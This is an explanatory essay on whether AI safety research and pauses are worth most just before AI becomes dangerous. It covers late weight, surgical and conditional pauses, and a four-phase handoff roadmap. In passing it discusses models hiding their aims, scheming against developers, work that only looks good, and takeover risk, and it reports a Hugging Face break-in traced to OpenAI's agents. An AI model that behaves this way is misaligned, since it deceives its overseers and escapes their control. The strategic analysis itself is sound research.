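# Is AI safety research worth most just before AI becomes dangerous?

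## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It includes work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended, and on safeguards that would limit the damage if alignment failed. Many people in the field believe that this work becomes more valuable as AI becomes more capable, so that a year of research on models just short of dangerous would be worth several years on earlier, weaker ones. Some of them conclude that if companies or governments can slow AI development only briefly, they should save the slowdown until dangerous systems are near.

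In *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander asked when a society should pause the development of more powerful AI if it can do so only once, for six months. Suppose dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in four years. The society could pause now or just before that point. Either way, dangerous AI would arrive after four and a half years, and safety researchers would get six extra months. Alexander preferred the late pause because researchers could spend those months on models that closely resemble the ones they are worried about, rather than on today's models.

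The example assumes that only six months are available, that using them now leaves none for later, and that somebody can recognise the last safe moment when it comes. It also assumes that development resumes at its old pace. Alexander doubted that it would after a simple six-month pause, because chips would keep improving during the pause and companies would then make up the missed progress in one jump. Progress that builds up in this way is called an overhang. If the pause happened today, the jump would start from models that are still some way from dangerous, whereas after a late pause it would start from models that are almost dangerous already.

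The danger threshold is the level of capability at which an AI system could cause a catastrophe if its safeguards or its alignment failed. A system above the threshold may still behave well, but if its developers are wrong about it, the result could be catastrophic. Crunch time is the period shortly before AI crosses the threshold. It has no fixed length, but people who use the phrase usually mean anything from a few months to a few years. A late slowdown is a pause or marked slowing of capability work (work that makes systems more powerful) during crunch time rather than now.

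Late weight is the number of years of earlier safety research that one year of research in crunch time is worth. With a late weight of five, the late pause in the example yields the equivalent of two and a half years of research at today's level, against half a year for the early pause. With a late weight of one, the pause's date makes no difference. The weight can also differ between the goals that extra time serves. In *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote a series of posts on slowing AI in 2023, listed technical safety research, governance research, action by governments, and growth of the safety field among these goals. He judged crunch time "roughly" more valuable than earlier time, but thought it unclear how much more, even for particular goals. Earlier time is plausibly more valuable for some goals, such as growing the field, since a student who enters in crunch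 time may finish training too late to help.

A developer's or country's lead is how long it could stand still before its nearest rival caught up. A company eight months ahead burns its lead if it spends those months on safety work, because it can't use them again. The alignment tax is the extra cost or delay of building a system safely rather than carelessly. Stein-Perlman pointed out that a developer can incur this tax only after the model that needs aligning exists. Six months gained today can therefore help only indirectly, through research that reduces the tax.

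### Three claims that people run together

People who favour waiting usually have one or more of the following in mind:

1. Safety research is more productive in crunch time than before it.
2. Slowing is scarce, so society should save it for crunch time.
3. Progress before crunch time may as well go faster, so that researchers reach the productive period sooner.

A reader can accept that late research is more productive and reject everything else on this list. Nora Belrose comes close to doing so. In the 2023 debate that Alexander described, she thought it was important for alignment researchers to have advanced models to experiment on, and that the armchair work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Yet in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), she opposed a pause at any date. She doubted that anyone could establish a global pause that achieved its aims,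 and she believed that enforcing one would raise the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny.

The case for saving depends on what a pause now would do to the chance of a pause later, and a little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Measure everything in years of research at today's productivity and write *w* for the late weight. A six-month pause now yields 0.5, and a six-month pause in crunch time yields 0.5*w*. If pausing now changes the probability of the late pause by some amount *d*, the net gain from pausing now is

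0.5 + 0.5*wd*,

which is positive whenever *d* is greater than −1/*w*. With a late weight of five, then, pausing now is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a late pause by less than 20 percentage points. With a late weight of ten the margin shrinks to 10 points. If pausing now leaves the later chance unchanged, or improves it, the society should want both pauses however large the late weight is. The opening example sits at the other extreme, where taking the early pause rules out a late one that was otherwise certain (*d* = −1), and there the late pause wins at any weight above one. The sum covers research only. It leaves out overhang, economic cost and what rivals do in the meantime.

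Stein-Perlman granted that a company that uses up its lead by slowing down now cannot use that lead later, and he noted that some policies would use it up for the company. A temporary ban on training runs above a set size (his example was 10^25 arithmetic operations) would hold back the leaders while smaller developers caught up. A rise in the price of computing power would slow everyone about equally and leave the lead roughly intact. But he thought that slowing AI now mostly would not make it harder to slow AI later, because rules that slow it today would mostly make similar rules more likely in future. He therefore accepts that time is worth more just before AI becomes dangerous, but for the most part does not accept that society must save its efforts to slow AI until then.

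Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, is more sceptical still. In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), she called the stock people imagine they are saving "pausing credit", and suggested that a pause now would greatly raise the chance of another. One commenter replied that people who speak of a limited number of months usually mean the lead over rivals who are not pausing, and that they knew of nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could be sustained for only a few months. This seems right, and it considerably narrows the case for saving, which is strongest for one company or country acting alone. Still, political patience might run out even under a treaty. Another commenter worried that an early pause with little to show for it would discredit the idea, and put the chance that pausing early makes a later pause less likely at about 50%. Even odds on the direction don't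 settle the matter, because the arithmetic above also depends on the size of the effect.

The case for speeding up needs the further assumption that moving faster now makes crunch time longer. If developers remove one year from the period before crunch time and crunch time stays the same length, researchers lose a year of early work and gain nothing, even with a late weight of a hundred. That is a net loss provided the early work was worth anything. Moving faster could lengthen crunch time by using up an overhang early, so that less progress remains for developers to make in a rush at the end. If removing one early year adds half a year of crunch time, the gain equals the loss at a late weight of two. In general, removing *a* early years to add *b* late ones is a gain when *wb* is greater than *a*, where *w* is the late weight. The value of *b* depends on how AI progress responds to being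 hurried and can't be inferred from *w*, so a person confident that late research is far better may have no view on *b*.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists these assumptions together, drawing on conversations with people who opposed slowing AI. Some said that faster capability work makes progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more than the length of the period. Others thought that speeding up now might force later progress to be correspondingly slower. A third group held that safety work is probably best done just before the risky systems arrive, so developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop. This last group thought early safety work so useless that delay would do no harm but little good. Only they were describing a late slowdown, and the other views could support going fast with no plan to stop.

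### A short history

The term "crunch time" is older than the argument about pauses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risk from advanced AI, had used it for the whole present age, which he compared to the hour before a final exam for humanity. By 2021 alignment researchers were using "final crunch time" for the last few months or years before the outcome is settled, and they soon dropped the word "final". They were asking how to prepare for that period. If most of the alignment work that will ever happen falls within it, then the main task in 2021 was to equip the people who would do that work. This was advice about skills and tools, and it would have made sense even to someone who thought it was impossible to slow AI.

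The idea plays a different role in Grace's December 2022 list, where it is a reason not to slow AI, alongside familiar objections about arms races and the difficulty of coordinating the whole world. Grace thought that many of the reasons on the list were at least somewhat wrong, and that people who cared about the risk had hardly considered slowing AI at all.

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking AI companies to pause for six months. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing. According to Alexander, all the participants thought AI was dangerous and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause. Part of the problem was that an immediate pause would end with the world roughly where it had been. Alexander called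 the alternative a "surgical pause", which would happen just before AI became dangerous and be shorter than the leading developer's lead over its competitors. The claim that safety research is worth most just before AI becomes dangerous, which Grace had encountered as an objection to slowing AI, now supported slowing it in this way.

In a post in the summer of 2026, Grace wrote that she often heard people say AI should pause at some point, but not yet. They told her that a pause at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the most advanced AI to work with, while an early one would use up goodwill and might turn the public against the whole effort if nothing terrible then happened. They also said that current models weren't dangerous anyway. One commenter, who was organising a protest at the AI companies, quoted a recent Anthropic statement that it expected it "would slow down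 or temporarily pause" if other developers verifiably did the same. Another pointed to a US government request to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and argued that a pause of sorts had already begun.

On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040, far longer than any lead would allow. Four days later, Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, answered people who wanted to wait for human-level AI before pausing because they thought AI would not be catastrophically dangerous until then and human-level systems would help with safety research. Human level coincides with the danger threshold only if those people are right about where the danger begins.

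The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened the same month, and OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) starts from the premise that a pause or slowdown "seems pretty likely" after this and similar incidents, although a conversation on the subject left its author warier of pausing. By 6 September, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, saw agreement forming near the top of the industry and quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Pachocki believed that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. People on either side of the argument about timing could accept that statement, because it does not specify how long "much longer" is.

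## Why research time close to danger might be worth more

People expect safety research to be most productive in crunch time for several separate reasons, and one can accept some and reject others. Stein-Perlman's crunch-time post in *Slowing AI* lists most of them among the things that will be different near the end: models will be more powerful, researchers will see more clearly what they are preparing for, more people will be trying to influence AI, and developers will have the system they need to make safe. Some of these changes follow from the models' capability, others come with nearness in time, and some happen only if people realise they are near the end. These differences matter for planning a slowdown because a pause holds capability still while time passes, and people may still not know how close the danger is.

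### Better models to study

Researchers learn little about whether a model would hide its aims from its developers by studying one too weak to hide anything. A safeguard that works against a clumsy model may also fail against a more skilful one. As models come closer to dangerous capability, researchers can provoke and measure more of the faults a dangerous system would have, and test remedies for them.

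Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that the company's experience supports this. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 strategy statement, he wrote, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." He did not say which work he meant. The most likely candidate is the training that turned the first version of GPT-3 into InstructGPT and ChatGPT, since he cites that change as early progress towards models that people can steer.

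The benefit probably varies between kinds of research. In *Slow down AI*, a page of personal notes, Matuschak thought that stronger models probably help with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. But he noticed that much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, had come from very small systems. Such research has less to gain from waiting for stronger models.

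This reason for preferring late research depends on how capable models are and hardly at all on the date. If developers paused at today's level of capability for ten years, researchers would still have models that differ from the dangerous ones in all the ways today's do. The argument also holds only if the dangerous system closely resembles the models that came before it. If that system works on a new principle, or if capability jumps suddenly, the last safe models could be a poor guide. One critic of Altman's statement thought he was ignoring both the chance of a sudden jump and the chance that alignment is too hard to solve as an engineering problem, even with access to earlier systems. Others in the discussion found a sudden jump implausible and saw no reason to plan around it.

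Getting close enough to danger to have such models also carries a risk. The AI safety company Conjecture compared each advance in capability to rolling a die that is more heavily loaded each time. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued that no existing theory lets developers determine which capabilities are safe in which model. If so, the models that researchers would learn most from are also the most likely to do harm while being studied.

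### AI systems as research staff

More capable models can also do some of the research. OpenAI's plan in 2023 was for AI systems to help people evaluate and monitor more complex models, and eventually to devise new alignment techniques. Some people describe plans like this as getting the AI to do the company's alignment homework. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind disputes that description of his own company and compares the arrangement to hiring. There is a lot of work to do, so he wants more workers who are as competent as possible, including more competent than he is. A new recruit may disrupt the team, or may produce work that looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it, and Shah thinks these risks are more severe with AI. Work that only looks good would make AI labour appear more productive than it was, which would distort estimates of late weight.

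How much AI labour adds also depends on how it combines with human skill. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two simple possibilities. Suppose that in crunch time AI systems contribute ten units of research for every one that a researcher produces alone. If the two amounts add up, the total is eleven, and doubling the researcher's skill beforehand raises it only to twelve. If AI labour multiplies her skill, doubling that skill raises the total from ten to twenty. Direct human research now is therefore fairly marginal on the additive model, whereas on the multiplicative model everything people learn now is worth ten times as much in crunch time. If the multiplicative model is right, someone who expects to supervise AI systems on a problem should work on it herself first, so that she can judge their results as a graduate supervisor would.

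AI labour, like the resemblance between models, depends on capability. But it depends on particular capabilities, which develop at different times, and programming came early. At the start of 2025, one safety researcher therefore proposed not starting any large project without a clear reason to do it now. AI agents could already complete coding tasks that took machine-learning researchers up to two hours (later agents manage much longer ones), but their ability to generate research ideas had improved more slowly. It might therefore be better to write a plan for an engineering-heavy project and wait until an agent could build it.

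The researcher compared this to a puzzle about space travel. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040, because propulsion would improve in the meantime. For research projects, they suggested assuming, as a starting point, that coding time halves every year. They recommended that anyone about to start a significant project write down why it needs doing this year and not in two years' time, when it would take a quarter of the engineering work. The researcher applied this test to the papers they had contributed to in 2024 and judged half of them mistimed. One had studied attacks and defences on models that were already out of date, so its findings were unlikely to last. The same study would take less work and be more relevant in 2026.

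Papers meant to influence policy or introduce a new research agenda were still worth writing early, because their ideas need time to spread. The researcher had also become better at research by doing projects that could have waited. One commenter read the advice to wait as a case for preparing for a final sprint on safety just before AI becomes too strong to control, but worried that people would mistime the sprint and start too late. Another asked whether the advice amounted to an argument for accelerating AI, since progress towards more powerful AI is the one kind of work that is always timely. It doesn't, because a person can postpone a project without wanting the tools to arrive sooner. But the advice does assume that the tools keep improving, so a researcher would gain nothing by waiting during a pause that froze coding agents at their current level.

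### Knowing what to prepare for

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the general argument for later work in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. (An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) He argued that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it.

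Ord's example was a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the main risk, or that she had chosen the wrong part of AI. Mainstream researchers might have done her work anyway, or she might have been more useful in policy. She could not have known any of this in advance, but working early exposed her to bad luck. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He attributed part of that gap to tools that people would build in the meantime, so he had already allowed for something like the advice on coding projects.

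OpenAI's history is an example of such nearsightedness. In notes to his statement, Altman recalled that people had once pictured advanced AI emerging from agents that competed with one another and evolved in ways nobody could really observe. Almost no one had predicted how far language models trained on human writing would go. He added that even OpenAI had not expected scale to matter as much as it did. A safety researcher who spent those years on competing agents might well have prepared for the wrong system.

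But Ord's figure does not apply directly to the argument about pauses. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and a leading subgroup said 2050, so he was comparing work done 25 to 35 years early with work done close to the event. The choice between a pause now and a pause later involves a gap of only two or three years. Researchers today have a fairly good idea of the kind of system they are dealing with, so nearsightedness probably matters much less over that period.

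Researchers have a clearer view near the end partly because they are closer in time to the danger and partly because they know they are close. Stein-Perlman expected more "strategic clarity" towards the end, especially among people who recognised that it was the end. For governance, this clarity may matter more than access to stronger models. An official drafting rules for AI gains much more from knowing which systems the rules need to cover than from having a stronger model to experiment on.

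### More people, and a system to make safe

Safety research will probably also have more people supporting it in crunch time. In an issue of his alignment newsletter, Shah summarised four conversations with researchers, including himself, who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved "by default". They expected to know more about the problem later, and thought the existing machine-learning community would try to fix it as evidence of it accumulated. *Slowing AI* also considers how governments might respond. Stein-Perlman did not think it obvious that a government response would be good, but expected it to do more good than harm.

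This growth counts towards late weight, which measures a year's work by everyone in the field. If each researcher is twice as productive in crunch time and there are three times as many of them, that year is worth up to six earlier years, or fewer if they duplicate each other's work. An individual deciding when to contribute may see the same growth as a reason to start now, while she is one of a few. Career advice can therefore favour early work even when the world as a whole would gain more from an extra year later.

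More people will get involved only if they can see that there is a problem, and not all of them will work on safety. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* said that greater awareness of AI risk had arguably backfired in the past, because it led some people to build more capable systems even faster.

The alignment tax is different because it applies to a particular system, which a developer might retrain more carefully or release later to allow further tests. An extra month before that system exists has no direct value for this purpose, so a late weight can't describe the difference, because calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. The developer must also recognize that this is the model that matters, and have enough of a lead, or enough agreement with its rivals, to be able to delay.

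Many of the differences on Stein-Perlman's list depend on whether people realise that AI is close to becoming dangerous. Suppose AI came within months of the danger threshold and nobody noticed. Researchers would still get part of the benefit, because they would have strong models to study and capable AI assistants. But new recruits and worried officials would not arrive, research would not shift towards the threats that were about to matter, and no developer would make large sacrifices for safety on a model it saw as just another in a series.

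The list has no numbers, and Stein-Perlman's caution about the size of the difference seems right, because some of the changes he expected could make late research time worth less. The world might look "much crazier" and change much faster, and each person would have less influence in a more crowded field. The reasons also overlap. A stronger model is both a better research subject and a better assistant, so multiplying separate estimates for the two benefits could easily count the same improvement twice.

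### Work that cannot wait

Ord gave several reasons for doing certain kinds of work early, and did not conclude that everyone should wait. Setting direction is one such kind of work, because a movement that is training specialists for the wrong risk gains more the sooner it changes course. Improving one's own abilities is another. A person who takes a degree at the start of a career has longer to use it, and an organisation that becomes more efficient early has longer to benefit.

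Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart. He judged it quite plausible that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early, the same advantage he gave to doing specific research late.

Ord was least sure about research that has to happen in a fixed order. Each stage of some research may rely on the one before, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Extra researchers do little to shorten such a sequence. The business examples Ord knew of suggested a delay of a couple of years at most. That would matter little to someone planning decades ahead, but it could be a serious problem for a late slowdown lasting six months.

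In a postscript he credited the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with a further argument for early work on specific risks. Nobody knows when the danger will come, and the number of people working on it is likely to grow. If it comes early, few people will have worked on it and the easiest useful work will still be undone, so an additional researcher would make an unusually large difference. Early work is therefore a hedge against the danger coming soon. A commenter on the copy of the essay crossposted from the Global Priorities Project, a research group, gave the example of AI that might become dangerous in either ten or fifty years, when most safety research will happen more than twenty years from now. Work done soon would then count for most in the ten-year case. Another commenter replied that whoever does the easiest work first leaves harder work to later researchers, which should cancel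 the advantage. That is partly right if the later researchers arrive before the danger does, but in the ten-year case most of them don't.

Early research also has benefits that are hard to get in any other way. Ord accepted that a field might need some early research to find out whether a risk is real, gain academic credibility and raise money. One of the Global Priorities Project's readers argued that a movement attracts researchers by doing interesting research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk about it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives building a strong AI safety community in China as an example of work that can't simply be put off, because it would probably take a long time.

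The extra value of late research time therefore depends partly on what people do beforehand. A year of crunch time would be worth less to a field with few trained researchers and no one able to check its AI assistants' work. Someone who expects a late year to be worth ten earlier ones still has good reason to care how people use those earlier years.

### The tenfold estimate and GPT-3 in 2010

In early 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, wrote that most of the safety community's work was "10x+ less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe". He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, after Conjecture had criticised one of his arguments. He had argued that safety researchers who avoid techniques like reinforcement learning from human feedback create an overhang, because people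 then underestimate what AI can do and catch up abruptly later. A LessWrong reader looking for the best defence of Altman's preference for short timelines linked to Christiano's comment as "Paul's argument".

Christiano's two reasons were that investment in safety and society's other efforts to adapt grow as the risk becomes more immediate, and that safety research itself becomes far more useful. He did not show how he arrived at the figure of ten, and he allowed that the average difference was smaller. For example, if nine in ten current projects are each worth a tenth as much as a late project and the other is worth as much as a late project, then late research is on average only about five times as valuable.

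From this he concluded that faster AI progress now tends to mean slower progress later, because some of what drives AI forward, such as building up investment, computing power and skilled staff, takes time however impressive the models look. He believed that the later time gained from past speedups was worth more than the early time lost.

Christiano's example was GPT-3, the OpenAI language model released in 2020. If someone had built it in 2010, he guessed, the world would have reached the capabilities of early 2023 in about 2018. Progress after GPT-3 would have been slower because researchers would already have found the easy improvements and been doing larger training runs. Between GPT-3 and the capabilities of early 2023, the world would have had eight years instead of three to respond to the risk and do safety research on models worth studying, and he thought it would probably have been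 better off.

This argument depends on progress slowing after an early advance, and the evidence for that is thin. In the same discussion, a contributor from AI Impacts said the group had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found that a large advance seemed not to affect the rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, hurrying brings every later stage forward by the same amount and adds no research time close to danger. But the work was unpublished, the data were limited, and the contributor's best guess was still that Christiano was right.

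Conjecture objected instead that AI did not have to develop through ever larger general-purpose language models. It thought the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 had set the field on this path, which it considered one of the worse ones for safety. If so, building GPT-3 in 2010 would have given safety researchers better models to study, but it would also have committed the world to a more dangerous kind of AI ten years sooner.

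In 2023, Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and he was not recommending acceleration. But he considered it fairly likely that he would later change his mind and decide that faster progress in 2023 would still have been beneficial, because safety work done then mattered so much less than work done closer to dangerous AI. He also thought that progress in 2023 could be doing significant harm if catastrophically risky AI turned out to be very close.

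## The case for one short slowdown just below the threshold

Christiano's tenfold estimate compares research done at different times, but a company can't work out from it when to stop or how long to wait. Scott Alexander's surgical pause was an early attempt to turn the comparison into a plan. Later plans have kept its outline, in which the leading developer stays ahead until danger is near, then uses its lead for safety work.

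### The surgical pause

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the biggest drawback of a long pause is that it gives "bad actors" time to catch up. If the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, a pause of 1.9999 years seemed right to him. That would give researchers and governments as much time as possible to prepare while still letting the West get there first.

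The figure is presumably a joke, since it leaves a margin of about 53 minutes. Nobody could measure a rival's progress that precisely, and Alexander admitted that a developer might not know how large its lead was or when dangerous AI was near. People who favoured a surgical pause suggested being very conservative about both. But a developer that stops well short of danger has weaker models to study, and one that assumes the smallest plausible lead has less time to study them. For example, a developer whose lead is probably two years but could be one would pause for only one year.

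The leading company could slow down without an agreement between companies or help from governments, because it would use up only its own lead. Agreements would allow more time, though. Alexander noted in 2023 that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something like this, and he found some of these promises more believable than others. The plan works only for the leader, because if the second-placed company paused, the leader would still build dangerous AI just as soon.

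Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the 2023 debate, worried that people who start a pause may not be able to end it on schedule. He pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. This seems a bigger worry for governments than for a company pausing alone, which loses ground to its competitors every month and so has strong reasons to end the pause early.

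### What a slowdown does to everyone else

Stein-Perlman proposed judging any slowdown by its side effects. He asked how it would change the time until somebody deploys dangerous AI, the length of crunch time, how careful the developers of that AI would be, and how willing developers would be to coordinate instead of racing. He thought coordination is easier when there are few leading companies, they trust one another, and they are all in the same country or allied countries.

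A slowdown can improve one of these and damage the rest. If a safety-conscious company that leads the field slows down today on its own, dangerous AI arrives slightly later, but less careful companies build it. The company that slowed is no longer at the front, where it could have lengthened crunch time. Stein-Perlman called this outcome bad. He was equally negative about all the leading companies agreeing to slow down immediately, because they would use up their lead over everyone outside the agreement. He said it would be "great" if the same companies waited and slowed down together in crunch time.

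He objected to slowdowns that let serious rivals continue, not to early slowdowns as such. He thought a magical slowdown that affected all dangerous AI equally would be great at any time, and so would a strong global treaty. But he thought a moratorium in the United States alone would be bad. After a short one, progress would speed up again when AI was stronger and time mattered more, and during a long one, companies outside its reach would take the lead.

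Stein-Perlman also had a different rule for ending the pause. Ideally, he wrote, the leading companies would keep going slowly until the risk of waiting any longer was as great as the risk of proceeding. Alexander's pause ends when a rival is about to catch up. If the rival is careless, the two rules give similar answers, because the risk of waiting rises steeply as the gap closes. If the rival is as careful as the leader, being overtaken would do little harm, so Stein-Perlman's rule would allow a longer pause. His rule would also end the pause sooner if the researchers finished early, since a company that had solved its safety problems four months into a two-year pause would have no reason to keep waiting.

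### Pauses triggered by tests

An anonymous researcher at a major AI company wanted a "conditional pause", triggered by a test instead of a date. Regulation would require developers to stop improving a system's capabilities once it reached a set level of risk on fairly standard evaluations, with some room for error. A developer could continue only after producing enough evidence that the danger wouldn't arise. The researcher's example used tasks from the evaluation group ARC Evals, which was testing whether models could spread copies of themselves without human help. Developers might have to stop when a model could do 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability.

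The researcher relied partly on the familiar argument that strong models allow better safety research. They also made a political argument, but said they were very uncertain about it. As models improve and the evidence of danger becomes clearer, more people will want to pause, so a pause that starts later should last longer. Support should be wider too, since most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system. And such a rule is easier to introduce because nobody has to give up something they are already doing.

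A flat ban on models stronger than GPT-4, the leading model of the time, would have been simpler to explain, harder to game and less likely to come too late. To avoid pausing too late, the researcher suggested setting the trigger low, for instance when an AI agent passes ten of ARC Evals' tasks. But a lower trigger means an earlier pause with weaker models, which is Alexander's trade-off again.

Another participant, who had proposed a pause starting in two years, replied that governments can't wait for a model to fail its tests before they start preparing. Climate treaties take a decade or more to arrange, and nuclear arms talks take years to start and several more to finish. The participant also thought that models might set off the remaining alarms in less than two years, and that the conditional pause might therefore come before the scheduled one. So even someone who wants a late pause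 may need to start preparing for it early.

A conditional pause can also last as long as the danger does, but this is realistic only if the regulation covers every serious rival. A company that adopts the same test on its own still has to restart when its lead runs out, or fall behind.

### The roadmap's four phases

In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote a supplementary alignment roadmap, which is probably the most detailed plan for a late slowdown so far. They describe it as a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished product.

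The roadmap is meant for circumstances much worse than those in the main scenario. A responsible company leads its rivals by only one to twelve months. Its leaders would make great sacrifices to prevent an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months, but would still lean towards proceeding. The plan could also suit a US government willing to regulate AI companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

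Greenblatt and Larsen divide the company's path into four phases:

1. Preparation has already begun. AI systems in this phase are too weak to pose major existential risks directly, and too weak to transform safety research. It lasts until AI makes the labour in AI research and development more than three times as productive, or can do virtually all of a fairly senior research engineer's job as it was in early 2025.
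2. In the second phase the company keeps scaling up its models while it reduces the risks from them and learns to get good safety research out of them. The models are now capable enough to do serious harm if they are secretly working against their developers and nobody takes precautions.
3. The company then pauses and burns most of its lead on safety work. By default it does so when its models reach the level of Min-Handoff AI.
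4. The last phase starts with the handoff, the point at which humans let AI systems take over safety research and the management of further AI development. From then on, the AI systems build their own successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions.

Min-Handoff AI has the lowest general capability at which a handoff would work if the system were also aligned. It must at least be able to automate AI research and continuing technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements. A model this capable can still be badly misaligned, so the purpose of the pause is to make it trustworthy enough for the handoff.

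Greenblatt and Larsen place the pause later than Alexander did. His developer stops below the danger threshold, while theirs probably crosses it during the second phase and relies on its safeguards for a while before pausing.

### Why stop at Min-Handoff AI

The main argument for slowing down so late is that AI labour then produces more safety research in each month of the pause. At Min-Handoff AI, the models can by definition do the research that the handoff requires. The company stops there because going further would be more dangerous and isn't necessary.

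A researcher who summarised the roadmap found its explanation for this stopping point "pretty fuzzy" and added a premise that Greenblatt and Larsen had not stated. The argument works only if, with the safeguards the company can expect to have, the existential risk before Min-Handoff AI is fairly low compared with the risk afterwards. Otherwise the company might lose control before it reaches the point where a pause would be more productive.

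Whether a late pause is better depends on the risk of reaching that point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company that pauses early faces a 60% chance of an AI takeover later on, and a pause at Min-Handoff AI would cut this to 45%. If reaching Min-Handoff AI carries its own 10% risk, the total risk from the late pause is about 50%, and waiting is worthwhile. If reaching it carries a 30% risk, the total is about 62%, and the company should have stopped early. The break-even point is a risk of about 27% on the way. A very productive late pause can therefore justify a good deal of danger beforehand, but not an unlimited amount, and the late weight alone doesn't measure that danger.

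It is also unclear how powerful Min-Handoff AI would be. Larsen's 80% interval for how much such systems would speed up AI research and development runs from 5 to 100 times. The range is wide partly because AI systems may be worse at conceptual safety work, where answers are hard to check, than at ordinary AI research. If they are much worse, they will be extraordinarily good at making AI more powerful by the time they can take over safety research. The pause would then come at a far more dangerous point than the phrase "lowest general capability" suggests.

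Greenblatt and Larsen list several cases in which the company should slow down earlier. One is that its safeguards may stop working before it reaches Min-Handoff AI. With so short a lead, though, they would generally accept some risk of losing control early on to get more time to prepare the handoff. Another is that the company has an unusually large lead, so it has time to pause both before that level and at it.

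If poor security lets China make most of its progress with stolen American models and algorithms, then slowing down in America slows China as well, and America loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early. American companies might then move at whatever speed China could manage by itself, and perhaps never stop completely.

There are also reasons to continue past Min-Handoff AI. The company might have strong reasons to think its models won't scheme (pretend to share their developers' aims while working against them) even when they are more capable. It might want more powerful systems for something other than a handoff, such as helping to create digital copies of human brains that could work at the speed of AI. Or its safety team might be unable to stop the scaling, and have to wait for stronger models to get even basic research done.

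The company should also hold off on slowing down if weak AI, rather than human understanding, is limiting the research. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the limit, because with smarter systems people would have to keep halting the work until they understood it well enough to be sure it was right. This implies that the value of a month's research levels off as AI improves, once people can't check results any faster. A plan based on research being worth more later needs some such limit, because otherwise it would always be better to wait for the next model.

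### Dividing a nine-month lead

Alexander's 1.9999-year slowdown would use almost all of the company's lead. Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to keep some of it in reserve, because the AI systems that take over will still have to build safe successors faster than careless rivals build unsafe ones, or find a way to delay those rivals. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A company that reaches Min-Handoff AI nine months ahead of its nearest rival could pause for six months and keep a three-month lead. With a late weight of five, that pause is worth 30 months of earlier research. If the company had instead paused for nine months before crunch time, it would have gained only nine months of research and reached Min-Handoff AI with no lead.

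After the handoff, an alignment tax makes the company's AI systems progress 20% slower than the rival's. The rival closes the gap by a fifth of a month each month, so a three-month reserve keeps the company ahead for 15 months. If the company had paused for eight months and kept one in reserve, it would have gained another ten months' worth of research but stayed ahead for only five months. A heavier tax shortens both periods. If careful development runs at half the rival's speed, a three-month reserve lasts six months and a one-month reserve lasts two.

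Suppose the company has overestimated its lead, which is really seven months. After a six-month pause it would still have a month in reserve, but during an eight-month pause the rival would overtake it. The reserve therefore protects against mistakes about the rival as well as leaving time for careful work later.

How to divide the lead depends on what the company learns during the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen would lengthen the pause if there were more signs that the models were scheming or if preparing the handoff was taking longer than expected, and shorten it if rivals were closer. The lead also need not be fixed, although the example treats it that way. From the second phase onwards, they want the company to use AI labour to gain more time, for instance by demonstrating the risks to governments or developing technology that would let countries check whether others were keeping an agreement.

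A company's lead limits how long it can pause and stay in front, but it could pause for longer if it let its rivals pass it. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this option. The company could put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever performed the handoff, and its sacrifice would show governments that it meant what it said. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that chief executives would agree to this, and rivals might not use the research properly. But they think it quite plausible that people will look back on this as the morally right choice.

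### What the authors expect from the plan

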